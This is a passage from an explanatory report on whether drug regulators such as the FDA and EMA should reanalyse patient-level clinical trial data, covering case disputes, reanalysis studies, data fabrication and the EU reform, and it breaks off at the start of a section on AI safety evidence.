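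The reviewers had the stronger argument about exclusions in this case. Patients who don't meet the entry rules should be about equally common in both groups, and there is seldom a good reason to remove them after some have died. The cause of a particular death is harder to judge, and an FDA doctor reading a file can also get it wrong.

### Celecoxib at six months and at the end

The celecoxib dispute was about how long a period the analysis should cover. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen can cause bleeding ulcers, and celecoxib's manufacturer, G.D. Searle, hoped to show that its drug was safer. In the CLASS trial, 3,987 people took celecoxib and 3,981 took ibuprofen or diclofenac, another older painkiller. The main outcome was a serious ulcer complication, meaning bleeding, a perforation or a blockage.

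*Gastrointestinal Toxicity With Celecoxib vs Nonsteroidal Anti-inflammatory Drugs*, by Silverstein, Faich and colleagues, reported the results for the first six months in a leading medical journal in September 2000. Many patients had stayed in the trial longer, and the FDA had the rest of the data.

| Serious ulcer complications | Celecoxib | Older drugs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, first six months | 11 | 20 | 0.092 |
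| All patients, full trial | 17 | 21 | 0.450 |
| Patients not taking aspirin, first six months | 5 | 14 | 0.037 |
| Patients not taking aspirin, full trial | 8 | 14 | 0.185 |

After the first six months, patients on celecoxib had six more complications and patients on the older drugs had one. The only significant result in the table comes from stopping the count at six months and leaving out people who took aspirin. Witter noted that the company had not planned the aspirin analysis in advance. When he also counted milder ulcers, celecoxib did better than ibuprofen. It did not do better than diclofenac on any measure.

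Searle had disclosed the later results to the FDA, and it had a reason for cutting the analysis off at six months. People who get stomach pain on an older drug may be the ones most likely to develop a serious ulcer. If they leave the trial early, the remaining patients will be less prone to ulcers, and the older drug will look safer than it is. By the company's count, serious complications were about 14 times as common in diclofenac patients who had stomach symptoms as in those who did not. Among celecoxib patients, they were only twice as common in those with symptoms. Early departures would therefore have lowered diclofenac's apparent risk much more than celecoxib's.

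Witter tested this by reading the case summaries himself. The company had counted only moderate or severe symptoms before a complication, but he counted mild ones as well. By his count the ratio was about 8 for diclofenac and 11.5 for celecoxib, which reversed the company's comparison. He acknowledged that such differences in judgement could change the conclusions people draw from the data.

His own ratios were too high because he counted patients with mild symptoms among those who had complications, but divided by the company's totals for patients with moderate or severe symptoms. In both the ibuprofen and celecoxib groups, 7.5% of patients left because of stomach symptoms, yet complications stopped after six months on ibuprofen and continued on celecoxib. These departures do not easily explain that difference. Witter suggested a new trial designed for the purpose as one way to find out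 how much they mattered.

The FDA kept the stomach warning on the label and added the trial's results. The argument continued in medical journals. Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe (2002) wrote in *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?* that an adequate analysis of CLASS suggested celecoxib might not be superior after all. Geis (2002) disputed their criticisms in *Pharmacia's response to editorial*, writing for Pharmacia, which by then owned the drug. Doctors who had read only the 2000 journal article could not have joined the argument because they did not have the later results.

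### Rosiglitazone and the case files

The dispute over the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, was less about statistics. After other research linked the drug to heart attacks, its manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, cited a trial called RECORD. Among its 4,447 patients, 321 of those on rosiglitazone died of heart disease or were hospitalised with it, compared with 323 of those on other diabetes drugs.

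Everyone in RECORD, a trial of rosiglitazone, knew which drug each patient was taking. A committee that did not know this ruled on possible heart problems, but only in the cases sent to it. In 2010, Thomas Marciniak, an FDA medical officer, read a large number of case files and found patients on rosiglitazone who appeared to have had serious heart problems that the trial had not counted. He thought that mistakes in handling the files had favoured the drug, and that the trial could not show it was safe. Reanalysing the final dataset would not have found these cases, because they were missing from it.

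In September 2010 the FDA sharply restricted the use of rosiglitazone and told GlaxoSmithKline to pay for an independent review of the trial's records. A team at Duke University reassessed the deaths, heart attacks and strokes without knowing who had taken which drug, and its results were close to the original ones. In 2013 the FDA lifted most of the restrictions.

Marciniak's reading raised a reasonable doubt that the Duke team's second reading largely removed. The Duke team had the advantage of not knowing which treatment each patient had received, though it still depended on what the clinics had recorded. If the FDA had treated its own reviewer's reanalysis as final, it would probably have kept the restrictions in place.

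### Aducanumab and two readings of the same data

FDA reviewers disagreed about the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab even though they had the same data and largely accepted the same calculations. Its manufacturer, Biogen, ran two trials with the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an early analysis suggested that they would fail. Biogen then analysed the larger set of data that had come in by the time the trials stopped. Compared with patients on placebo, those on the high dose declined 22% less in one trial (with a p-value of about 0.01) and about 2% more in the other.

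Biogen argued that the second trial had failed because too few of its patients had received the full dose for long enough, and because a few had declined unusually fast. The FDA's clinical reviewers were largely persuaded. They treated the first trial as strong evidence and did not think the second seriously undermined it. Tristan Massie, the statistical reviewer, thought the two trials contradicted each other. He objected that Biogen came up with these explanations after seeing the results, and he did not believe the evidence as a whole showed a benefit.

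In November 2020 a panel of outside advisers sided with the statistician and voted almost unanimously against the drug. According to *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, some of the panel also thought the agency had become too friendly with the company. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, under a scheme that allows early approval on indirect evidence. Here, the evidence was that aducanumab removes a protein called amyloid from the brain. FDA reviewers also wrote lengthy rebuttals of the panel's criticisms, citing results from two similar drugs still in development.

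Both sides could see the doses, the fast decliners and the conflicting results, but they disagreed about how much weight to give an explanation proposed after the results were known. More analysis of the same data would not have settled that. Another trial might have, and the FDA required one as a condition of approval, but Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended the trial early.

### How often reviewers and companies disagree

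Nobody seems to have published a count of how often FDA reviewers get a different result from the company. The sulfinpyrazone, celecoxib, rosiglitazone and aducanumab cases do not show how often this happens, because they are well known for the disputes they caused. An undisputed review with matching results would not have attracted the same attention.

Counting these discrepancies would also be hard. An FDA manager's informal survey, described at the Institute of Medicine workshop, found that the agency's statisticians had no standard procedure for judging the quality of a company's data, so two reviewers might record the same discrepancy differently. Researchers could search the FDA's published reviews of approved drugs, but the agency does not generally publish its full reviews of drugs it rejects, and reviewers and companies probably disagree most about those.

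## How often reanalysis of trial data changes the conclusion

Academic researchers have tried to measure how often reanalysis changes the conclusion of a published trial. About a third of the reanalyses in one survey did so, but none did in three later studies, which obtained usable data from 31 trials in total. The results differ mostly because the researchers had access to different trials and reanalyses, and because the analysts did different things with the data.

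### A third of published reanalyses

Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues (2014) produced the higher figure in *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data*. They searched MEDLINE, a database of medical articles, for reanalyses of randomised trials published up to March 2014. They counted only reanalyses that used the patient-level data and addressed the same hypothesis as the original trial. The team screened nearly 3,000 articles and read 226 in full, according to a Stanford University news article, *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say researchers* (Conger, 2014). They found only 37 reanalyses from more than three decades of research.

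Thirteen of the 37 reanalyses, or 35%, led to a different conclusion about which patients doctors should treat. Nine implied that doctors should treat more patients, one that they should treat fewer, and three that they should treat different ones.

That split probably reflects who did the reanalyses. At least one of the original trial's authors took part in 32 of them, and a team that goes back to its own data may well be looking for benefits it missed the first time. Only five reanalyses came from entirely independent authors, so at least four of the nine that favoured wider treatment involved someone from the original team.

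Conger describes two of the changed conclusions. One trial tested sclerotherapy, in which doctors inject clotting chemicals into swollen, bleeding veins in the gullet. The original analysis found that the treatment reduced deaths but did not prevent further bleeding. The reanalysis used a different statistical model and found that it prevented further bleeding but did not reduce deaths. The other trial compared two ways of dosing a drug for anaemia, and its conclusion changed when the analysts applied an updated haemoglobin threshold for starting treatment.

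Neither example involves a mistake in the ordinary sense. The analysts most often changed the statistical methods (18 reanalyses) or how the outcome was defined or measured (12). Some also found errors, such as the inclusion of ineligible patients. Four reanalyses changed the direction of the treatment's effect, two changed its size and four changed whether it was statistically significant. These changes account for at most ten of the 13 reanalyses that reached a new interpretation, so at least three did so without any of them.

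Timothy Platts-Mills and Christopher Jones, two American academics in emergency medicine, soon wrote to the journal to object that the survey had searched only articles that MEDLINE labelled as clinical trials. They knew of at least seven reanalyses of a single trial of a clot-dissolving drug for stroke. The search had missed all of them, and five did not carry the label.

Ebrahim and Ioannidis (2015), in *Reanalyses of Trial Results*, accepted the point but replied that an unrestricted search would have returned 112,330 articles. They ran a simpler extra search and found reanalyses of four more trials. They thought two of these might change which patients doctors treat. In one, the original investigators had switched to an intention-to-treat analysis and found a significant benefit from a blood-thinning drug where their first report had found none. Adding all four would raise the share of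 changed conclusions from 35% to 37% (15 of 41), so this flaw in the search probably made little difference to the percentage.

Publication bias is a bigger problem. John Ioannidis, the survey's senior author, told Conger that the high share of reanalyses reaching a different conclusion "may be partly an artifact", because a reanalysis that merely confirms the original is very hard to publish. He and Ebrahim later suspected that the share would fall if journals were more interested in reanalyses regardless of their results.

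Selective publication could have a large effect. Suppose researchers carried out 400 reanalyses, and 20 of them (5%) changed the conclusion. If journals published 13 of those 20 and only 24 of the other 380, a later search would find 37 reanalyses, 13 of them (35%) with changed conclusions, as Ebrahim and colleagues did. The 400 is invented, and nobody knows how many unpublished reanalyses exist, but the example shows why 35% is a poor estimate of the chance that reanalysing an ordinary trial will change its conclusion.

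### Three attempts that found no changed conclusions

A fairer method is to choose the trials first, ask for the data and count every result. Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues did this for 37 trials in *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals* (2018). (The match with the earlier 37 is a coincidence.) All the trials had appeared in the *BMJ* or *PLOS Medicine*, two medical journals that require authors to share trial data, but the researchers obtained usable data for only 17. Investigators on nine trials never replied or stopped replying, those on six refused, and one team asked for £607 to prepare the data for two trials.

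One researcher then repeated each trial's main analysis as the article described it. The results matched in full for 14 trials. One article did not explain its methods clearly enough to repeat them. The remaining two contained small errors that did not affect the conclusion.

One of those errors was in a trial of a brief therapy to prevent suicide attempts. Its authors had treated repeated attempts by the same patient as if they were unrelated. When Naudet and colleagues corrected this, the rate of attempts with the therapy was still 0.17 times the rate with usual care, and the confidence interval widened slightly, from 0.07–0.46 to 0.06–0.49.

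Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, came closer to a regulator's work. They listed the 292 main trials behind European drug approvals from 2017 to 2019, picked 62 at random and asked the companies for the data. They received data for ten, after a median wait of 253 days. Data for 13 of the other 52 were unavailable because an extension of the trial was still running. For others, companies cited confidentiality or judged that the project lacked scientific merit. Forty of the 52 trials belonged to companies with a data-sharing policy.

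The analyst worked from the data and the trial protocol. He did not see the company's results, statistical analysis plan or code, so he had to make many analytical choices himself. He knew, however, that regulators had approved the drugs, and could guess that most of the trials had succeeded.

All ten conclusions were reproduced, but only five on the first attempt. The researchers classed the other five as "reproduced with verification", meaning that the first attempt led to a different conclusion and the analyst then corrected the discrepancy after seeing the company's statistical plan. If the researchers had stopped at the first mismatch, they would have reported that half the trials failed to reproduce.

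The analyst caused some of the discrepancies himself. In a trial of esketamine, a treatment for depression, he mistakenly included six patients who were not in the randomised part of the trial. In a trial of cladribine, a drug for multiple sclerosis, he counted one patient twice because the patient had been screened twice and the anonymised data did not show this. The company had explained the double screening in its reviewer's guide, which the researchers did not have.

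In *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (2022), Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues attempted a similar reanalysis of 130 trials from ten leading surgical journals. They obtained data for only four trials and reproduced the results of all four.

| Study | Trials chosen | Trials with usable data | Conclusion held | Conclusion changed | Upper limit for the true rate of change |
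|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naudet and colleagues | 37 | 17 | 16 | 0 | 21% |
| Siebert and colleagues | 62 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 31% |
| Bergeat and colleagues | 130 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 60% |

The last column shows the upper end of an exact 95% confidence interval, calculated without the one trial that Naudet and colleagues could not check.

All ten reanalyses left the trial's conclusion unchanged, but ten trials are too few to show that changes are rare. If reanalysis would change the conclusions of 10% of such trials, researchers who checked ten of them would still find no changes 35% of the time (0.9^10). If the true rate were 20%, they would find none 11% of the time. The chance falls to 2.5%, the cut-off for the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, when the true rate reaches about 31%, so the result is compatible with any rate from zero to almost one in three.

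Treating all 30 trials as one sample lowers the upper limit to about 12%. This figure is rough because the trials came from quite different places and the three studies, all of which Florian Naudet worked on, had overlapping methods.

These results also depend on what the researchers accepted as a match. Naudet and colleagues had planned to count any difference of more than 2% as a failure, but dropped the rule after a couple of trials because it was sometimes meaningless. Siebert and colleagues discussed any difference of more than 0.10 standard deviations with a clinician. In one esketamine trial, the company's estimate was −0.45 and theirs was −0.57, a gap they judged clinically minor. For the diabetes drug semaglutide, they found gaps as large as that between −1.05 and −0.82. The company said nobody could match its figures exactly from anonymised data, even with its code. These judgements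 seem reasonable, since both semaglutide figures indicate a large benefit, but someone stricter would have counted fewer matches.

### Why a third and none can both be right

The confidence intervals assume that the trials with data are similar to those without. Naudet and colleagues warn that they may not be, because authors who are confident in their results may be more willing to share data. If ten of the 52 trials whose data Siebert and colleagues never saw would have failed reanalysis, the true failure rate in their sample would be 16%, but they would still have counted ten successes out of ten. However, some reasons for withholding data, such as a trial extension that is still running, have little to do with whether the main result is right.

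The surveys also counted different kinds of reanalysis. Those that Ebrahim and colleagues collected often deliberately changed the statistical method or the outcome measured, whereas Naudet's and Bergeat's teams repeated the published method, including its debatable choices.

One of the surgical trials shows how much such a check can miss. The trial had the necessary data for only 88 of its 203 patients, and the original analysis included only those 88. Bergeat and colleagues repeated that analysis, got the same answer and counted the trial as fully reproduced, whereas an FDA reviewer would have wanted to know what happened to the other 115 patients.

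Repeating a calculation doesn't test how the authors describe the result, either. In one esketamine trial, the difference between the higher dose and placebo was not statistically significant. Under the protocol, the company should not then have tested the lower dose for significance. The journal article reported a p-value of 0.027 for the lower dose anyway and presented the trial as supportive evidence for the drug. Siebert and colleagues reproduced the results but criticised this presentation. A reader with the protocol and the article could have spotted the problem without any patient-level data.

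Whether a reanalysis changes the conclusion also depends on the form of the data it starts from. Naudet and colleagues had mostly received cleaned data ready for analysis, and they thought this left little room for a different conclusion. They contrasted their work with the reanalysis of Study 329, a trial by the drug company SmithKline Beecham of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. The original article presented the drug as safe and effective. A later team went back to the case report forms and found that it was not effective and had serious safety problems.

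Siebert and colleagues mention a second reanalysis that changed a finding. It suggested that the original analysis of TORCH, a trial of inhaled drugs for chronic lung disease, had overestimated the benefit. The reanalysts attributed the difference to possible miscounting of outcomes in the trial.

The reanalyses of Study 329 and TORCH both used data from platforms through which companies share trial records. In late 2019, three such platforms held about 8,000 trials. Siebert and colleagues found 88 publications that had used the data, but only three were reanalyses. Two were those of Study 329 and TORCH, and the third, of a heart trial called SMART-AF, reached much the same conclusion as the original.

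Two changed conclusions out of three is more alarming than 35%, but it is less informative because few people reanalyse trials that nobody doubts. Study 329 was an obvious trial to recheck because researchers already knew that the original report was misleading. Burgwinkel and colleagues cite a review of 172 requests for data from an American repository of heart, lung and blood research, in which only two people wanted to reproduce a published result.

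Burgwinkel and colleagues' own reanalysis of a rectal cancer trial is one of the exceptions. The teams largely confirmed the trial's main findings, but they also found that the article had misdescribed some patient groups. For example, they had to move the boundary between two age groups by a year to match the published results. Such an error could mislead a doctor about a subgroup, but it did not change the trial's main conclusion.

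### When the data are false

Repeating the calculation on invented data will usually confirm the published result. To detect the fabrication, the analyst has to look for patterns that real patients would be very unlikely to produce.

In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), Carlisle, an editor at the journal, examined all 526 randomised trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020. He had patient-level data for 153 of them. He called trials "zombies" if he thought their false data were so extensive that a journal would have had to retract them.

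| What Carlisle could examine | Trials | False data found | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article and patient-level data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Article only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

Carlisle did not choose the 153 trials at random. At first he asked for data only when something made him suspicious, such as text copied from another paper, incredible results or an author with a history of false data. He asked for data from 16 of the first 314 trials. In early 2019 the journal began routinely asking for data from trials from the countries that submitted the most papers (China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey). Carlisle then had data for 137 of the next 212 trials, including some from other countries.

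Suspicion explains less of the 44% than one might expect, because Carlisle found false data in 8 of the 16 trials from the first period and 59 of the 137 (43%) from the second. But the second group was not a random sample of the world's trials. Over the whole study, the rate ranged from 2 of 11 Japanese trials to 9 of 10 Egyptian ones. Carlisle asks whether his distrust of some countries led him to find more false data in their trials.

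The 44% is not a rate of fraud, because his definition of false data included copied tables, duplicated rows, impossible values and incorrect calculations, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. He alone decided which trials to call zombies, and he describes this reliance on his opinion as the most important problem with the study.

The comparison with the 2% is still striking, and a second result supports it. Carlisle also tested the summary figures for patients' characteristics at the start of each trial, such as average age and weight, because random assignment should rarely produce groups that are extremely different or extremely alike. For 61 of the 73 trials with false data, the test did not give a p-value below 0.01, the threshold for an unusual result. A journal that requested patient-level data only when the summary looked odd would have missed most of the trials with false data.

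The journal published one trial after five revisions and only then asked for its data. The spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns, and Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on it. When he sorted the rows by age, height and weight, he found many blocks of copied numbers. He could also miss problems when he had the data. In another trial, he overlooked repeated sequences of numbers until the fourth revision, and the authors then explained that a medical student had made the data up.

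Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, later re-examined 209 of the trials from March 2019 to March 2020. They classed 62 as "concerning", 51 of them because of false data. Those 51 make up 24% of the 209, compared with the 29% that Carlisle reported for almost the same period. Bramley and colleagues drew on the journal's original investigations, so their similar figure does not independently confirm Carlisle's. They found that every trial with problems serious enough for retraction was a single-centre trial. These trials also tended to have fewer authors, but nothing else reliably distinguished them from the rest.

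*Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025), a short letter, describes the journal's later attempt to request data for every trial that went to peer review between June 2023 and February 2024. The journal received patient-level data for 59 of the 68 trials analysed. For six trials, the authors reported errors in their own papers after receiving the request, without any other prompting.

This is a rare measurement of the deterrent effect that the Institute of Medicine had suggested. It is rough because authors might have found some of the errors anyway and Bramley does not say how serious they were. He also did not recompute any results, so his letter cannot show whether false data had become less common.

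### What a regulator could expect

Authors sent data for 87% of the trials in Bramley's letter, compared with 46%, 16% and 3% in the three studies that asked after publication or approval. As Bramley notes, authors have more reason to cooperate before a journal has accepted their paper. A drug regulator has even more leverage. If it requires patient-level data with every application, it will receive data from all applicants, not only the confident ones. It can also record every reanalysis, including those no journal would publish.

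None of the academic samples is much like that caseload. The trials behind European approvals come closest, because companies ran them to get drugs onto the market. But that sample includes only approved drugs, so it leaves out any main trial with a serious flaw that led a regulator to reject the drug. For the approved drugs, regulators may have made companies correct mistakes before outsiders saw the results.

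The three studies that found no changed conclusions also looked only at main outcomes, which companies usually plan and check most carefully. Results for side effects and secondary outcomes may be less reliable. The FDA's disputes over celecoxib and rosiglitazone, for instance, concerned later results and missing cases that repeating the published analysis would not have tested.

Carlisle's 44% is even harder to apply to drug applications. All the worst trials in the later study came from single centres, but a company's main trial often involves dozens of clinics, so one dishonest clinic can corrupt only part of the data. FDA inspectors also visit some of them. Drug applications may still contain false data, but submissions to an anaesthesia journal cannot show how often.

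A regulator that only repeated each company's main calculation would probably confirm most of them. The rate of changed conclusions would almost certainly be below 35%, but the run of 30 successes is too short to justify a forecast of zero. Reviewers are more likely to reach a different conclusion if they question the company's choices, return to the case report forms or search for invented patients, but no study gives a usable estimate of how often that would happen.

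A regulator could get a better figure from its own files. If it logged 100 consecutive reanalyses and none changed the main conclusion, the upper limit for the true rate would fall to about 4%.

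## What Europe's drug regulator decided without routine patient-level data

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) judges many of the same drugs as the FDA but has not routinely received patient-level data in a form it can analyse, so its decisions are a natural comparison. Reanalysis would look valuable if EMA often approved drugs that the FDA rejected after redoing the calculations, but the FDA's extra work might look unnecessary if the two agencies nearly always agreed.

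They do nearly always agree. But there are several explanations for this, and most of them would hold even if reanalysis were very useful.

### How EMA reviews an application

A company can apply to EMA for a single authorisation that covers the whole EU, through the "centralised procedure". Teams from national drug agencies lead the assessment on behalf of an EMA committee. These teams have worked mainly from the company's summaries and study reports.

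Assessors have also seen some details of individual patients, but often as PDF listings, according to ECA Academy's *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials*. In the earlier blood pressure example, an assessor could look up patient 0417 in a PDF, but she would have to copy out the figures for all 200 patients before she could recalculate the average.

EMA may legally request raw data from a company at any time, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA To See If Reviewing Patient-Level Data Can Speed Up Drug Evaluations*. It has usually sent the company questions instead, which can include requests for extra analyses. In the arthritis example, an assessor worried about the dropouts could ask the company to recalculate the response rates with all of them counted as failures.

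This is a middle course between accepting a summary and reanalysing the data, because the assessor chooses the analysis and the company runs it. It can expose a result that depends on one debatable choice, but the assessor has to know what to ask and trust the company to calculate the answer correctly. It is also slow, because EMA stops the clock on its review while the company prepares its answers. In its annual report for 2025, EMA put the average stop at 159 days, though some of that time presumably goes on questions unrelated to trial data.

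### 107 applications at two agencies

*A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2019) compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. The researchers worked for the agencies. The agencies' first decisions agreed in 91% of cases, according to Paquet's legal commentary on the study. Agreement rose to 98% once the agencies had ruled on resubmitted applications and companies' requests for re-examination.

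When the first decisions differed, the FDA was usually the stricter agency. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, counted eight drugs that EMA approved and the FDA initially declined, and one, the blood cancer drug ixazomib, that the FDA approved and EMA initially declined. The agencies' final decisions still differed on two drugs. EMA approved corifollitropin alfa, a fertility treatment, and ataluren, for a muscle-wasting disease, but the FDA approved neither.

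The EMA and FDA most often made different decisions because they disagreed about whether the drug worked. The second most common reason was that they had received different clinical data, according to ESPL Regulatory, a consultancy. Pink Sheet's *EMA And FDA Claim 'High Concordance' In Approval Decisions* (2019) adds that the disagreements about efficacy came from reviews of the same data. FDA reviewers may have recalculated something and got a less favourable result, or both agencies may have accepted the company's figures and weighed them differently, as the FDA's own reviewers did with aducanumab.

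There is some support for the view that EMA gets the same answers as the FDA with much less work. If the FDA's recalculations often exposed drugs that did not work, and EMA had no other way to spot them, EMA would have approved many drugs that the FDA kept off the market. It did so for two of the 107, which would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 7%.

Siebert and colleagues' ten successful reanalyses of European approvals are consistent with this reading.

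### Why the agreement is weak evidence against reanalysis

Two agencies that approve most applications will often agree by chance. Suppose each independently approved 95% of applications at random. Both would approve about 90.25% of the drugs and both would reject 0.25%, so they would agree 90.5% of the time. The 95% is invented, but if most applications succeed, 91% agreement is less impressive than it sounds.

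A more serious problem is that EMA may benefit from the FDA's reanalysis without doing any itself. Companies often submit the same trials to both agencies, and a company that expects FDA statisticians to examine its data has a strong reason to check the data first. EMA then receives summaries of data that the company prepared for the FDA's much closer inspection.

The FDA also often sees the application first. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *EMA, FDA Analysis Shows High Degree of Alignment in Drug Approvals* reports that companies in the study sent more applications to the FDA first than to EMA first. Suppose FDA reviewers find a serious error in 5 of 100 applications, and the companies correct their figures and accept a narrower use for each of the five drugs. The companies then send the corrected results to EMA, which approves all 100 drugs on the same terms as the FDA. The agencies would agree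 on every drug, even though reanalysis had changed the outcome for five of them.

The agencies also have joint expert groups on subjects such as biostatistics and inspections. These groups do not make joint decisions, but EMA suggested in its account of the study that they may contribute to the alignment. So the study did not compare a regulator that reanalyses data with one that works in isolation.

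The order of submission also makes the disagreements harder to interpret. FDAnews' *FDA and EMA on the Same Page for Most Drug Approval Decisions* reports that when a company applied to the FDA first, it was "not uncommon" for EMA to receive more mature data. If the FDA rejected a drug after one year of follow-up and EMA approved it after two, they may both have been right about the evidence they had. Some of the FDA's eight initial rejections may have come before the more mature data were available, so supporters of reanalysis can't count all eight as problems that EMA missed.

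Counting approvals also leaves out much of what reanalysis affects. The FDA's work on celecoxib and saxagliptin led to disputes about label warnings, and both drugs stayed on sale. An agency that approved the same drug with a weaker warning would still count as agreeing.

Regulators can approve the same drug but analyse the same trials differently. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined cancer drugs that the FDA had approved through faster routes and other regulators approved later. Of the 28 EMA approvals, 19 relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed in at least one of the three parts of the analysis that the researchers compared. Someone counting only approvals would record 28 agreements. These drugs are not typical, because regulators often approve cancer drugs quickly on early or indirect evidence, which leaves more room for interpretation.

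Finally, the sample of 107 included only applications on which both agencies had reached a decision. It would therefore leave out the cases in which reanalysis would have mattered most, where one agency found a fatal flaw in the data and the company gave up without taking the drug to the other agency.

The comparison counts against the strong claim that a regulator without patient-level data will approve many drugs that the FDA would reject. It cannot show what would happen if no regulator reanalysed anything.

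### EMA tries reanalysis for itself

In a better test, the same assessors would write a recommendation based on the company's summary, then examine the patient-level data and record whether they changed their minds. EMA had a chance to do something like this in a pilot that began in September 2022, but its published findings are mostly about whether participants found the data useful.

EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, an interim report from 2024, describes the pilot's design. EMA aimed to include about ten applications over two to three years, some for new drugs and others for changes to existing authorisations, such as a new use. Companies and national assessment teams volunteered. Analysts would use the data to check efficacy and safety, model how the amount of a drug in the body relates to its effects, and choose clinics for inspection.

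EMA also wanted to find out who should do the work, so it planned to try national teams, its own staff and an outside contractor. By December 2023 the pilot had taken in five applications, and national teams and the contractor had both completed analyses successfully. The contractor risked being less flexible if EMA had fixed the tasks and deadlines in advance. This limitation matters because one odd result usually raises further questions for a reviewer.

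EMA surveyed the participants that month. For assessment and decision-making, 83% of respondents saw added value in having the data when the company applied. For choosing clinics to inspect, 93% did, mainly because the data could help inspectors plan sooner and use their time better.

These percentages are less precise than they sound. The 83% includes anyone who saw a benefit in at least one of five areas, one of which was better teamwork. EMA did not say how many people answered. The respondents were also taking part in a voluntary pilot, so they may have been keener on reanalysis than their colleagues. Most importantly, the survey measured opinions, not how many recommendations changed or how many errors the assessors found.

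The more specific findings are more informative. Assessors sent companies fewer questions because they could answer some themselves. They also learned that some statistical analyses had pitfalls and that regulators should not routinely ask companies for them. National agencies that were not leading an assessment could use the data as well, and some ran their own analyses before commenting. EMA published no figure for the questions or time saved. (The average clock stop did fall by 46 days between its peak in 2022 and 2025, but EMA credits a separate project with shortening it.)

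Participants thought statistical analysis was most valuable for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits did not clearly outweigh their risks. They were less enthusiastic about doing it every time. According to slides EMA published on the interim results, "analyses should not be conducted routinely", though they could remove some questions and sharpen others.

EMA proposed a compromise in which it would produce simple tables and charts of the data for every application and save deeper analysis for selected ones. *Submission of clinical study data at EMA* (Psarelli, 2025) gives complex applications and those from uncooperative companies as examples that might qualify for deeper analysis.

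This would save a lot of work, but it depends on recognising which applications need a closer look. The lung disease trial with its groups swapped might not have seemed contentious, and neither might many of the trials in which Carlisle found false data. The simple checks might catch such problems if they use the patient-level data, but probably not if they only repeat the company's tables. Closely checking a random sample of ordinary applications would help show how much the selection misses.

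The pilot also exposed a shortage of skills. The national agencies had limited knowledge of the standard data formats, and their experience of analysing trial data varied widely. They needed more statistical programmers, biostatisticians and specialists in modelling drug effects. EMA found no evidence that the extra work had impaired any assessment, but the workload was light, with only five volunteered applications.

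By June 2025 the pilot had included ten applications, according to Psarelli. Six were for new drugs with a full set of evidence and two were for biosimilars, which are close copies of existing biological medicines. The other two were for changes to existing authorisations. EMA extended the pilot and planned further reports for late 2025 and late 2026, but it does not appear to have published either by December 2026.

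The latest account of the pilot is in EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from an April meeting of the group that oversees data work at EMA and the national agencies. By then the pilot included more applications and more national agencies. EMA staff told the group that the pilot had shown "clear added value" for assessing efficacy and safety, modelling drug effects and overseeing how companies run trials. The minutes give no numbers to support this. The pilot was due to run until the end of 2026.

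### What the new EU law requires

EMA began preparing to receive the data routinely before any effect on decisions had been measured. At the April meeting, its staff explained that the EU's reformed medicines law would require companies to submit clinical trial data electronically with most first applications in the centralised procedure. Regulators could choose how much of the data to analyse and for what purpose.

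This is a change from an earlier approach. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an October working draft, proposed that, as a general rule, companies submit detailed summaries and add supporting raw data only if the regulator asked.

The duty looks weaker for drugs that national agencies approve for their own countries. Under the compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026), a national agency "may, where appropriate" require a company to provide raw data. The same text shortens the time for examining an application from 210 days to 180, so agencies that ask for the data will have less time to use them.

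| | FDA | EMA before the reform | EMA under the reform, as its staff describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| When companies send patient-level datasets | With the application | When EMA asks, or as volunteers in the pilot | With most first applications |
| Who runs extra analyses | FDA reviewers, sometimes with the company's help | Usually the company, at EMA's request | Regulators or the company |
| How much the regulator recalculates | At least the main result, as a rule | Little outside the pilot | As much as it chooses |

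The European Parliament gave the reform final approval on 25 November 2026, as The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* reported. Parliament and the Council still had to sign and publish the two main laws, according to CursDeGuvernare's Romanian news report *Noi norme europene pentru industria pharma*. The laws take effect 20 days after publication, but EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* describes a transition period lasting until 2028. Pink Sheet's *EMA Eyes 2028 For US-Style Routine Submission Of Clinical Trial Raw Data* also gives 2028 as EMA's target for routine submission of raw trial data.

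Under the reform, companies will have to hand over the data, but regulators won't have to reanalyse all of it. This could preserve some of the deterrent effect that Bramley's letter hinted at, because companies won't know in advance how closely regulators will look. It could also cost less than reanalysing everything.

The extra work may be modest for companies that also apply to the FDA, but a company that sells only in Europe would have more to do. The trial data that companies submitted to EMA's pilot followed SDTM and ADaM, the formats the FDA requires. Pink Sheet's *Data Packages, Inspections & Delayed Submissions* reported that participants might be able to reuse packages prepared for other regulators.

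Regulators have more to prepare. The agencies in the pilot preferred different software and disagreed about whether to store the data centrally or separately. In April 2026 EMA was about to survey national agencies on the tools and training they would need, and the oversight group wanted a discussion of how to fund the work and which parts to prioritise.

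## What counts as raw evidence for an AI safety claim

A drug regulator that wants raw evidence can ask for SDTM and ADaM datasets, and companies will know what that means. AI developers have no equivalent standard package, so a reviewer has to start with the claim and work out which records it depends on.

### One claim from a 2026 system card

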